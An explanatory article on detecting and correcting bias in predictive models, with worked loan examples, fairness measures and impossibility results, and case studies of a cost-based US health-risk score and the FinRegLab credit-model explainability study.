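# Using model transparency to detect and correct bias: adjusting models, retraining on diverse data, and fairness constraints compared

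## How a model comes to be biased and the three ways of correcting it

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how predictive models treat different groups of people and how to correct unjust treatment. Banks, hospitals and courts use these models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, how ill a patient will become, or whether a defendant will offend again, and then act on the estimates. Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers in educational and employment testing were already proposing rival definitions of a fair test in the 1960s and 1970s. The dispute revived in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use.

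A developer trains such a model on past records, each containing inputs, such as income, and a target, which is the quantity the model learns to predict. The target may differ from what the model's users care about. A feature is any information the model uses, whether an input or a pattern it has formed internally. Race, sex and nationality are protected attributes, meaning that unequal treatment based on them is legally or morally suspect. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute without being one itself. Bias is a systematic difference between groups in a model's decisions or errors, which may or may not be wrongful.

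### A model that never sees the group

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B, and predicts repayment with a model whose only feature is the applicant's district. The repayment rate is 90% in the north and 60% in the south, and is the same for both groups within each district. But 800 of the applicants in group A live in the north, compared with 200 in group B. The bank approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 80%, so it approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. That amounts to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The southerners who would have repaid have the most reason to complain, and they number 480 in group B and 120 in group A.

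Every record in this example is correct, and the bank never gave the model data on group membership. The gap arises because district is a proxy for group membership. In the formal model in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), the rule also uses only a person's features, and group membership adds no information once those features are known, yet the rule can still be biased. Fairness through unawareness, the policy of deleting the protected attribute from the inputs, fails for this reason.

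Proxies also work in combination, so checking features one by one can miss them. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure their joint strength by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from everything else. They report the model's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The bank's district feature would have an AUC of 0.80. In their data, the AUC was 0.69 for race in the COMPAS records, 0.93 for sex in the widely used Adult income dataset, and 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays.

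### Where the bias comes from

Proxies are one of several ways a model can become biased. Sometimes the target is wrong, because developers often cannot record what they care about and train on a stand-in instead. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) classes this as measurement bias. If a bank wants to predict who will repay but trains on past approvals, its model will predict whom its loan officers would approve. In other cases the target is right, but the labels, meaning its recorded values, are wrong more often for one group. For example, patients with poor access to doctors go undiagnosed, and police who concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods record more arrests there. The training records may also include few or no members of a group. Finally, the population a model is used on may differ from the one it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. If a large employer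 opens in the south and repayment there rises to 85%, a model that the bank trained on older records will still predict 60%.

Ceccon and colleagues tested which of these defects does the most damage. They altered the training records in seven datasets in controlled ways and tested the resulting models on unaltered records. Their main measure was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of deserving people to whom the model gives the favourable prediction. Removing the disadvantaged group from training changed this gap surprisingly little. The gap by race in the COMPAS data went from 0.17 to 0.16, and the gap by sex in the chest X-rays rose from 0.01 to 0.06. The largest increase was in the Adult data, from 0.08 to 0.21. Flipping labels had a far larger effect. When the researchers relabelled a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative, the gap by sex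 in Adult reached 0.21, and when they relabelled all of them it reached 0.55. The same two changes produced gaps of 0.09 and 0.48 in the chest X-rays.

Flipped labels did more harm when the data contained strong proxies for group membership, plausibly because a model can learn from group B's corrupted labels to score B lower only if the features let it tell B apart from A. In the COMPAS data, where proxies for race are weak, the corruption lowered true positive rates in both groups and barely changed the gap between them.

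Contrary to a common assumption, these results suggest that adding data from a neglected group may not correct a model's bias, and may worsen it if the new records have the same biased labels. The results are not decisive, however. Five of the seven datasets are tables, where a formula fitted to one group may work fairly well for another, and this may not be true of images. The test records were also "unbiased" only in that they were random samples of the original data, so they could contain the same errors.

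### What inspection can and cannot show

Some models, such as points cards, need no separate explanation. Each feature on the card adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, so an auditor can read off the penalty for living in the south. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reserve the word "interpretability" for how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees mostly lack this property, but an auditor can use feature attribution, a family of methods that divide a model's prediction among its input features.

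*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the average prediction, reveals a person's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. Because the result can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders.

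Suppose the bank adds income to its model, so that the model uses two features, district and income, and that half the applicants in each district have high incomes. In the south, the new model predicts a 45% chance of repayment for applicants with low incomes and 75% for those with high incomes. In the north, it predicts 85% and 95%. The average prediction is 75%. A high-income applicant from the south has a predicted chance of 75%, and the bank refuses the loan.

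- Income first: the expected prediction rises from 75 to 85, the average of 75 and 95. Adding the district brings it back to 75. Income contributes +10 and district −10.
- District first: the expected prediction falls from 75 to 60, the average of 45 and 75. Adding income brings it back to 75. District contributes −15 and income +15.

The Shapley values are the averages, +12.5 points for income and −12.5 for district. They add up to zero, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average one. Nobody would guess from the prediction alone that the applicant had lost 12.5 points because of their address. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, applies the same idea to groups. A model may favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that outcomes balance while the treatment differs. Ferrara tests for this by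 training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the Shapley values alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently.

However, computing an expected prediction when income is unknown requires choosing how to fill it in. Suppose that four in five southerners have low incomes and four in five northerners have high ones, so that the average prediction drops to 72%. For the same applicant and model, the district's share is −11 points if incomes are drawn from all applicants, but −18.5 if they are drawn only from people who match the applicant on the known feature. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

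Correlation between features causes a second difficulty. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets, meaning that retraining the same model with a different random seed could reverse which of two features ranked higher. In their lending example, income and the debt-to-income ratio can each rank first about half the time. They proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete at once, and they conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable in such data. Proxies for the same attribute tend to correlate with one another, so the problem tends to affect the very features an auditor examines. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models restores stability, but the resulting ranking contains ties.

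Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved more broadly that for moderately rich classes of model, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious features. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can do better. For the southern applicant, this means changing the district to north and running the model again, which gives 95%. Someone can also choose an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair, a practice known as fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats this as a structural risk of every explanation produced after the fact.

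Attribution cannot settle two questions, even when it works perfectly. The first is whether the bank should use the district at all. Repayment differs between districts, and people disagree about whether that justifies using it. In the user study in *Explaining Models* (2019), participants' judgments of a model's fairness depended partly on their prior position on using a particular feature. The second question is how large the gap in approval rates is between groups. If each group lived half in the north and half in the south, the southern applicant would still lose 12.5 points, but the bank would approve 50% of both groups. An auditor has to know who belongs to which group to distinguish that situation from one with approval rates of 80% and 20%.

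### Measuring a gap

With group data, an auditor can sort the bank's 2,000 decisions by what the model predicted and what would have happened. This produces a confusion table, and most fairness measures are ratios calculated from its counts.

| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 80 | 180 | 20 |
| Refused | 120 | 80 | 480 | 320 |

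| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all who would repay | 84% | 66% |
| Selection rate | share of all approved | 80% | 20% |
| True positive rate | share approved among those who would repay | 86% | 27% |
| False negative rate | share refused among those who would repay | 14% | 73% |
| False positive rate | share approved among those who would default | 50% | 6% |
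| Precision | share who would repay among those approved | 90% | 90% |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. Its usual legal form is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the comparison group's. The bank's ratio is 0.25. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this rule as a general convention in fairness research. Equalised odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates, while equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. Predictive parity requires equal precision. Calibration extends that idea to scores, so that among people with the same score, the same fraction should turn out positive in each group. In *Trade-offs Between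 Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) sort these measures into three families: independence, which includes statistical parity; separation, which includes the error-rate measures; and sufficiency, which includes predictive parity.

The bank's model satisfies predictive parity exactly. It is also calibrated, because its score depends only on the district and the two groups repay at the same rate within each district. It fails statistical parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. How much that matters depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the relevant criterion may be equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold.

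The table also shows whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real bank never learns. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, point out that statistical parity does not require this information, which is one reason it is so common in legal and professional frameworks. Recorded outcomes may also contain the bias under investigation. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites an experiment in which resampled hiring data appeared to reach parity on the traditional measures, while audit-study data still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%. Small groups add noise, and Ferrara recommends statistical tests instead of a fixed threshold.

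### Why the measures conflict

The quantities in the second table are not free to vary independently. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, PPV for precision (its other name is positive predictive value) and N for the number of people in the group. The group then contains pN positives and (1 − p)N negatives, so that

true positives = TPR × pN

false positives = FPR × (1 − p)N

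Precision is the true positives' share of everyone selected, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the second line by the first gives the same ratio in other terms. Setting the two equal and solving for FPR yields

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain the COMPAS dispute. It holds for any classifier. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to their odds of being a positive, p/(1 − p). The false positive rates will therefore differ unless the groups have equal base rates or the model makes no false positives. If the bank kept precision at 90% and brought the true positive rate to 60% in both groups, its false positive rates would have to be 35% in group A and 13% in group B.

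In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups, and both were right. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the difference in reoffending rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Their true positive rate was also higher, which widened the gap.

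Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, and the average score of the positives, x, and of the negatives, y, to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. If this holds for two different values of p, then y must be 0 and x must be 1, which is perfect prediction. Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three families. Bargh and colleagues give an example of satisfying two, using hypothetical mortgage data for groups with base rates of 33% and 10%. Their classifier's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are all 30% in both groups, so it does no better than random selection.

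How much this matters in practice is debatable. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that nobody needs exact equality. They found many combinations of error rates and precision that satisfy all three demands within five percentage points, provided the base rates differ by less than about 20 points. This is possible because the identity fixes the ratio between the false positive rates, so when both rates are small, their difference is small too. If the bank made only very safe loans, with 95% precision and a true positive rate of 20%, its false positive rates would be 5.5% and 2%. Results on real data were mixed. Equal treatment of boys and girls in a Ukrainian mathematics exam was feasible at any selection size, but in a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, it was feasible only when selecting 5 to 10% of people. The experiment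 used the true outcomes to search for a suitable set of people, so it shows that a fair selection exists but not that a model could find one from the features.

Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who adjust their behaviour in response to the rule, so a larger reward for good behaviour can raise one group's base rate to match the other's. But if complying is harder throughout one group, equal precision requires the stakes to differ between the groups.

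### Three corrections

Model adjustment means changing a model's target, inputs or internal features in response to what an inspection found. The bank could drop district and predict from income alone. If incomes do not vary by district, it would then approve the better-paid half of each group, and the adverse impact ratio would rise from 0.25 to 1. It would still make 1,000 loans, but 850 would be repaid instead of 900, and precision would now differ between the groups, at 91% in group A and 79% in group B. If income follows district, as in the correlated version of the example, income becomes the proxy, and the bank approves 68% of group A and 32% of group B. Removing every trace of group membership does not solve the problem, because Smola and Smola proved that when base rates differ, features stripped of group information both overall and within each outcome carry no predictive signal.

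Retraining on more representative data means collecting new records from under-represented groups and training the model again. It suits a model that makes errors about a group because it has too few examples. It would not help the bank, whose records already cover both groups correctly, because more records would only confirm the 90% and 60% figures. Reweighting and resampling are related methods that take less work. Reweighting changes how much existing records count, and resampling changes how often they appear, but neither adds new information.

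A fairness constraint is a penalty or limit on differences between groups. Developers apply it during training, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises, or afterwards to the model's outputs, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each group. They need group data and must choose among the measures above, but they don't need to diagnose where the bias came from. This is convenient but risky, because making results worse for the better-served group, known as levelling down, also satisfies a limit on the gap.

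The research literature usually groups corrections by when they are applied. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a 2024 review that counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing. Retraining on new records counts as pre-processing, as do reweighting and resampling, although most pre-processing research reworks existing data. Fairness constraints fall under in-processing or post-processing. Model adjustment does not fit into a single category. Choosing a new target or deleting an input changes the data, while editing the internal features of a finished network changes the model after training, which none of the three categories clearly covers. The timing of a correction also affects who can make it. Post-processing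 requires no access to the training data or the model's internals, so it is often the only correction available to an institution that bought its model from a vendor.

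## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores at an academic hospital.

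The model calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, which record a patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Its developer deliberately left out race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

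### How the researchers found the bias

Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial model's outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had this model's inputs and target, along with the bills and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They checked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, a form of calibration with health as the outcome.

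Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Because a count of conditions depends partly on who gets a diagnosis, the researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The researchers estimated that the gaps in blood pressure and blood sugar correspond to differences in overall mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

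The same comparison with cost as the outcome showed almost no gap. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The developer had trained the model to predict cost, and it did so well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

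Some standard fairness measures would have missed the problem or indicated bias against White patients. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, an adverse impact ratio of about 1.6 in their favour. They were over-represented because they were sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, but their illness warranted an even larger share.

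### From unequal spending to unequal scores

Suppose two patients, one white and one Black, each have five equally severe chronic conditions. The white patient sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $12,000 a year. The Black patient has trouble getting time off work and transport to the clinic, so they see specialists less often, and their care costs $10,200. A model trained on many such records learns that fewer specialist visits in one year go with lower spending in the next. It predicts $12,000 for the white patient and $10,200 for the Black patient, so a programme with an $11,000 cut-off admits only the white patient.

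Both predictions come true, so checking them against the bills will reveal no error. If each additional condition adds $1,800 a year, the Black patient needs a sixth condition to get the same score as the white patient with five. That is close to the one-condition gap the researchers found at the 97th percentile.

The model needed proxies to do this, and the claims evidently contained them. Without them, the model would have overestimated Black patients' spending, so Black patients would have cost less than white patients with the same score.

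### What a list of important features would have shown

An auditor who applied a feature attribution method such as SHAP to this score would probably have found that past costs, diagnoses and medications contributed most. These are all sensible predictors of future spending, and race would not have appeared among the features. But if the method showed that the Black patient in the example lost points for seeing few specialists, an alert auditor might have asked whether the score was rewarding access to care.

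But attribution doesn't test whether a model has the right target, so the most important thing to know about this model was that it predicted cost. To show that low spending hid unmet need, the auditor would also have needed each patient's race and later health, neither of which was an input.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) generalise this point in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide based on their work with dozens of organisations. They distinguish a model's actual target from its ideal target, the one that would best inform the decision. In their experience, a mismatch between the two is the most common source of bias, and basic checks of the data or the model's accuracy won't reveal it. Finding it requires stating the ideal target and testing the score against it. They also advise against concentrating on whether race is an input, because a model with a biased target will be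 biased either way, and including race may help a model with the right target predict need better.

### Changing the target

To gauge the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result, the study's best known, is a benchmark, because the simulation used patients' actual illness counts, which a model can only estimate in advance. Commentators sometimes mistakenly present it as the effect of choosing a better target, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) do in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

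In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three models on two-thirds of the hospital's data, changing only the target each one predicted. All three used the same method and left out race. The researchers then ranked the remaining patients by each model's predictions. The table shows what the top 3% in each ranking accounted for.

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
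|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, but the group then accounted for less of the hospital's total spending. This may matter little to the programme, because care management mainly prevents medical crises and does not reduce overall spending. The group's share of avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays, hardly changed.

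The developer repeated the original analysis on its national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected because the new target included health, which was also used to measure the bias. Still, the existing inputs contained enough information about illness to remove most of the gap. The researchers studied only whom the score would select, not whether patients became healthier.

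Doctors' judgment did much less to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

The other two corrections suit this case less well. More records of Black patients would have helped the model predict their costs, which it already did accurately. A constraint requiring equal selection rates would have reduced the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 12%. A constraint requiring equal illness at equal scores would need the same health data that changing the target needs, though it might suit an organisation that does aim to predict spending. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) recommends that developers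 in that position build fairness into the quantity the model optimises.

### When a better target is hard to find

Changing the target requires a better measure of need. When an organisation has only cost data, removing inputs may help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisits the care management problem by training a simple and a complex model to predict future costs. At every programme size tested, the simple model identified more patients with high medical needs than the complex one. A plausible explanation is that many of the extra inputs help predict who will receive care rather than who needs it.

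Building a new target can also take a lot of work. The playbook describes a hospital that was worried about its emergency triage index, which combines a nurse's judgment with a forecast of the resources a patient will use. Emergency doctors and nurses first listed the conditions they would not want to miss. A second team then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. This made it possible to show that the index caught critical conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients.

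Health measures can also be biased, because a count of diagnoses misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) demonstrates this with a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. Compared with a standard that also counts diabetes found by blood tests, the model underestimated risk in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was an input. Blood tests and blood pressure readings are less subjective, but they too exist only for people who seek care. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues therefore recommend checking a score against several measures of need.

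The programme itself can also distort the records. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed synthetic data released by the original researchers and found that cost reflected illness with substantially different accuracy in enrolled and unenrolled patients. Enrolled patients are supervised more closely, so they may receive more care and have higher bills than unenrolled patients with the same number of conditions. If a developer trains the next version on those bills, past enrolment could raise a patient's future score.

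Even with perfect records, someone would have to choose among several defensible targets. In the hospital experiment, avoidable costs and chronic conditions were both reasonable choices, yet the Black share of the top group differed by almost six percentage points between them. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), which uses the same case, points out that comparing error rates is no simple way to choose between targets, because each target defines an error differently. The sickest patients are also not necessarily those whom extra care would help most, and estimating that benefit is harder than predicting illness.

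### Cost-based scores and US rules in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear how many scores still predict cost. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used scores by how well they predicted cost, but there appears to be no comparable count of developers that have since changed their target. Users may not know whether their own score predicts cost. In the playbook's worked example, the team using a score can say only that it predicts "risk", and the auditor has to find the target in the developer's promotional material. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that audits record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why they thought the stand-in was adequate.

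*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, introduces a metric based on how easily a model can learn from each group's records. When the researchers used total costs to define risk, the metric differed between high-risk Black and white patients. That difference disappeared when they used chronic conditions instead, but significant racial differences remained among lower-risk patients. The metric could help developers compare targets early on, although someone still has to propose the alternatives.

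A more visible change has been the removal of race from clinical tools. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. Removing race is a different correction and would not have changed the health-risk score.

US law on such scores is unsettled. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, a rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to "patient care decision support tools". According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, the rule required organisations to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when using these tools. A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025. HHS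 announced in June 2026 that the ruling concerned provisions on gender identity and that the core protections remained in effect, so the duty to address racial discrimination appears to remain.

HHS has meanwhile narrowed a second protection, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A final rule issued in 2026 ended the department's use of disparate impact, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Under that principle, a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects even if it never mentions race. A complaint about a score that excludes race would ordinarily depend on it.

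## Consumer credit models: explaining a disparity and removing it

The health-risk score went wrong because it predicted cost when its users cared about illness. A lender's model usually has a better target, since whether a borrower defaults is close to what the lender wants to know. Default records can still reflect past discrimination, because an unfairly high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. Lenders have no obviously better target to switch to, so they have mostly adjusted the model's features. An analyst finds the features that contribute most to the gap between groups, then transforms or deletes them. A common example is replacing income with the debt-to-income ratio.

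Lenders developed this routine for scorecards with few inputs. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with researchers at Stanford's business school to test whether it also suits machine-learning models with hundreds of inputs. Blattner and Spiess (2023) report the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, an update of a 2022 study.

### The data, the models and the vendors

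The data came from one of the three main American credit bureaus and covered a representative sample of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. The researchers selected over 600,000 of them who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They counted an applicant as defaulting if, within two years, the applicant had a serious card delinquency, had a card debt written off by the lender, or went bankrupt. The 652 features included payment history, balances and recent applications for credit, but not credit scores, location or estimated income. The researchers inferred race from names and addresses, and compared Black and Hispanic applicants (the "minority" group) with white applicants. In the training data, 21% of the minority group defaulted, compared with 11% of white applicants.

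Two of the four models used 44 features chosen by a statistical procedure, and the other two used all 652. One of the 652-feature models used XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The table shows each model's accuracy and its adverse impact ratio, with the approval cut-off set so that the predicted default rate among approved applicants was 5%.

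| Model | Features | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The larger models were more accurate and had smaller disparities, possibly because a small model depends heavily on each of its features, including those that correlate with race. None of the four models had gone through the fair-lending review that a real lender would conduct, so their disparities are probably larger than those of models in use.

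Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. All sell software for explaining or managing models, so they had a commercial interest in the results. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and the investment firm Flourish Ventures funded the research, and the first two also have a stake in how regulators treat lending models. The researchers anonymised the results and changed the companies' code names between chapters, so readers cannot tell whose product did well. They also ran open-source tools, including SHAP; LIME, which approximates a model near one applicant with a simpler formula; and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy falls.

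### Finding the features behind the gap

The first task was to list the ten features that contributed most to the disparity in each model. To check a list, the researchers reweighted the white applicants so that the list's top feature had the same distribution in both groups. If white applicants had fewer bankruptcies, for example, those with a bankruptcy would get more weight. The researchers then recalculated the adverse impact ratio for the reweighted population, without changing the model.

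Blattner and Spiess report that equalising the top feature raised the ratio by 0.17 on average, and equalising the top three together raised it by 0.25. Equalising almost any feature makes two groups more alike, so these gains need to be compared with the gain from a randomly chosen feature. In the XGBoost model, the top feature raised the ratio by 0.12, compared with 0.04 for a random one. In the logistic model the figures were 0.18 and 0.14, so the feature lists added much less there.

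The better tools considered both how much the model relies on a feature and how strongly that feature correlates with race. Tools that measured reliance with SHAP beat the random benchmark in 98% of the single-feature tests, while the three tools that ignored reliance beat it in only 19%. One of those three looked for the features that best predicted race, which is a reasonable way to find proxies but doesn't show whether the lending model uses them.

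Yet even good tools produced different lists of features. The most reliable tools shared almost eight of their ten features for the two small models, but fewer than six for the two large ones. Among all the tools based on SHAP, the average overlap for the large models was only two features in ten. Part of the disagreement was superficial, because a large model may treat mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate features. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 broader categories, the overlap among the SHAP tools rose to between three and four.

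### How different lists can both be right

Two different lists can both pass the test because features are correlated. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a late card payment or a late car-loan payment, and it receives 100 applications from each group.

| | Minority applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Both flags | 40 | 16 |
| Card flag only | 5 | 2 |
| Car-loan flag only | 5 | 2 |
| Neither flag | 50 | 80 |

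The lender approves 50 minority applicants and 80 white ones, a ratio of 0.63. An auditor can handle the card flag in several ways.

- Equalise it. The auditor gives more weight to white applicants with a card flag until they make up 45% of their group, as they do in the minority group. Most of them also have a car-loan flag, so that becomes more common too. The white approval rate falls to 54%, and the ratio rises to 0.93.
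- Erase it from minority applicants' records. Of the 50 who were refused, 45 still have a car-loan flag. The lender approves 55, and the ratio rises only to 0.69.
- Delete it from the model. The lender now refuses only people with a car-loan flag. It approves 55 minority applicants and 82 white ones, a ratio of 0.67, and the seven extra borrowers have all been late with a card payment.

The two flags are interchangeable in this example, so equalising the car-loan flag would also give 0.93. A tool that identifies either flag has found the pattern behind the gap, but acting on that flag alone barely narrows the gap.

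A second test in the FinRegLab study was similar to erasing the flag. The researchers changed all ten listed features in the direction that should help minority applicants and left everything else alone. They measured the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' average predictions divided by the standard deviation of the predictions. In the logistic model, it fell from 0.57 to 0.05. In the XGBoost model, it fell only to 0.51, and the adverse impact ratio at a 10% cut-off worsened from 0.63 to 0.51. Ten features are a large share of the logistic model's 44 but a small share of the XGBoost model's 652. In a complex model, the same change can also raise one applicant's predicted risk and lower another's.

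Refused applicants face a similar problem. American lenders must tell them the main reasons for a refusal. The researchers asked the tools for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. The tools proposed an average of eight changes for the logistic model, which reversed 80% of refusals, and 62 for XGBoost, which reversed 36%. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* warns that explanations supplied by a model's owner can also mislead an auditor.

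### Dropping features, reweighting and automated searches

The researchers then asked for fairer versions of the models with similar accuracy. Two companies recommended deleting the features that contributed most to the disparity. One recommended reweighting the training records, so that defaults by minority applicants counted for less. Three other methods, one built by the research team and two supplied by companies, searched automatically through many possible models.

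Deleting features worked badly on the XGBoost model. The better of the two proposals reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, and the worse one reduced accuracy without making the model any fairer. This fits the example of the two flags, because the remaining features still carried much of the same information about the groups. Deletion looked better on the logistic model, but there the researchers had also replaced the deleted features with new ones, so the result doesn't show the effect of deletion alone. The credit bureau had also hidden the names of some features, so the companies could not use their knowledge of lending to choose what to delete. An experienced analyst who knew those names might have done better.

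Reweighting had almost no effect. The automated searches had a much larger one, and the table shows the fairest XGBoost model from each. The original models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants when the lender accepted anyone with a predicted default risk below 20%. The ratios are calculated from these approval rates.

| | Minority approvals | White approvals | False approvals in the minority group | Adverse impact ratio |
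|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 56% | 78% | 52% | about 0.72 |
| First search | +10 points | +2 points | +7 points | about 0.83 |
| Second search | +11 points | no change | +8 points | about 0.86 |
| Third search | +20 points | +8 points | +16 points | about 0.88 |

None of these models levelled down, since approvals of white applicants stayed the same or rose. However, the false approval rate, which appears to be the share of eventual defaulters whom the model would approve, rose in all three cases. When these borrowers default, lenders lose money and the borrowers damage their credit records. Part of the gain in the third case came from the new model approving more people in both groups at the same cut-off. A lender with a fixed amount to lend would have to tighten the cut-off and would lose some of that gain.

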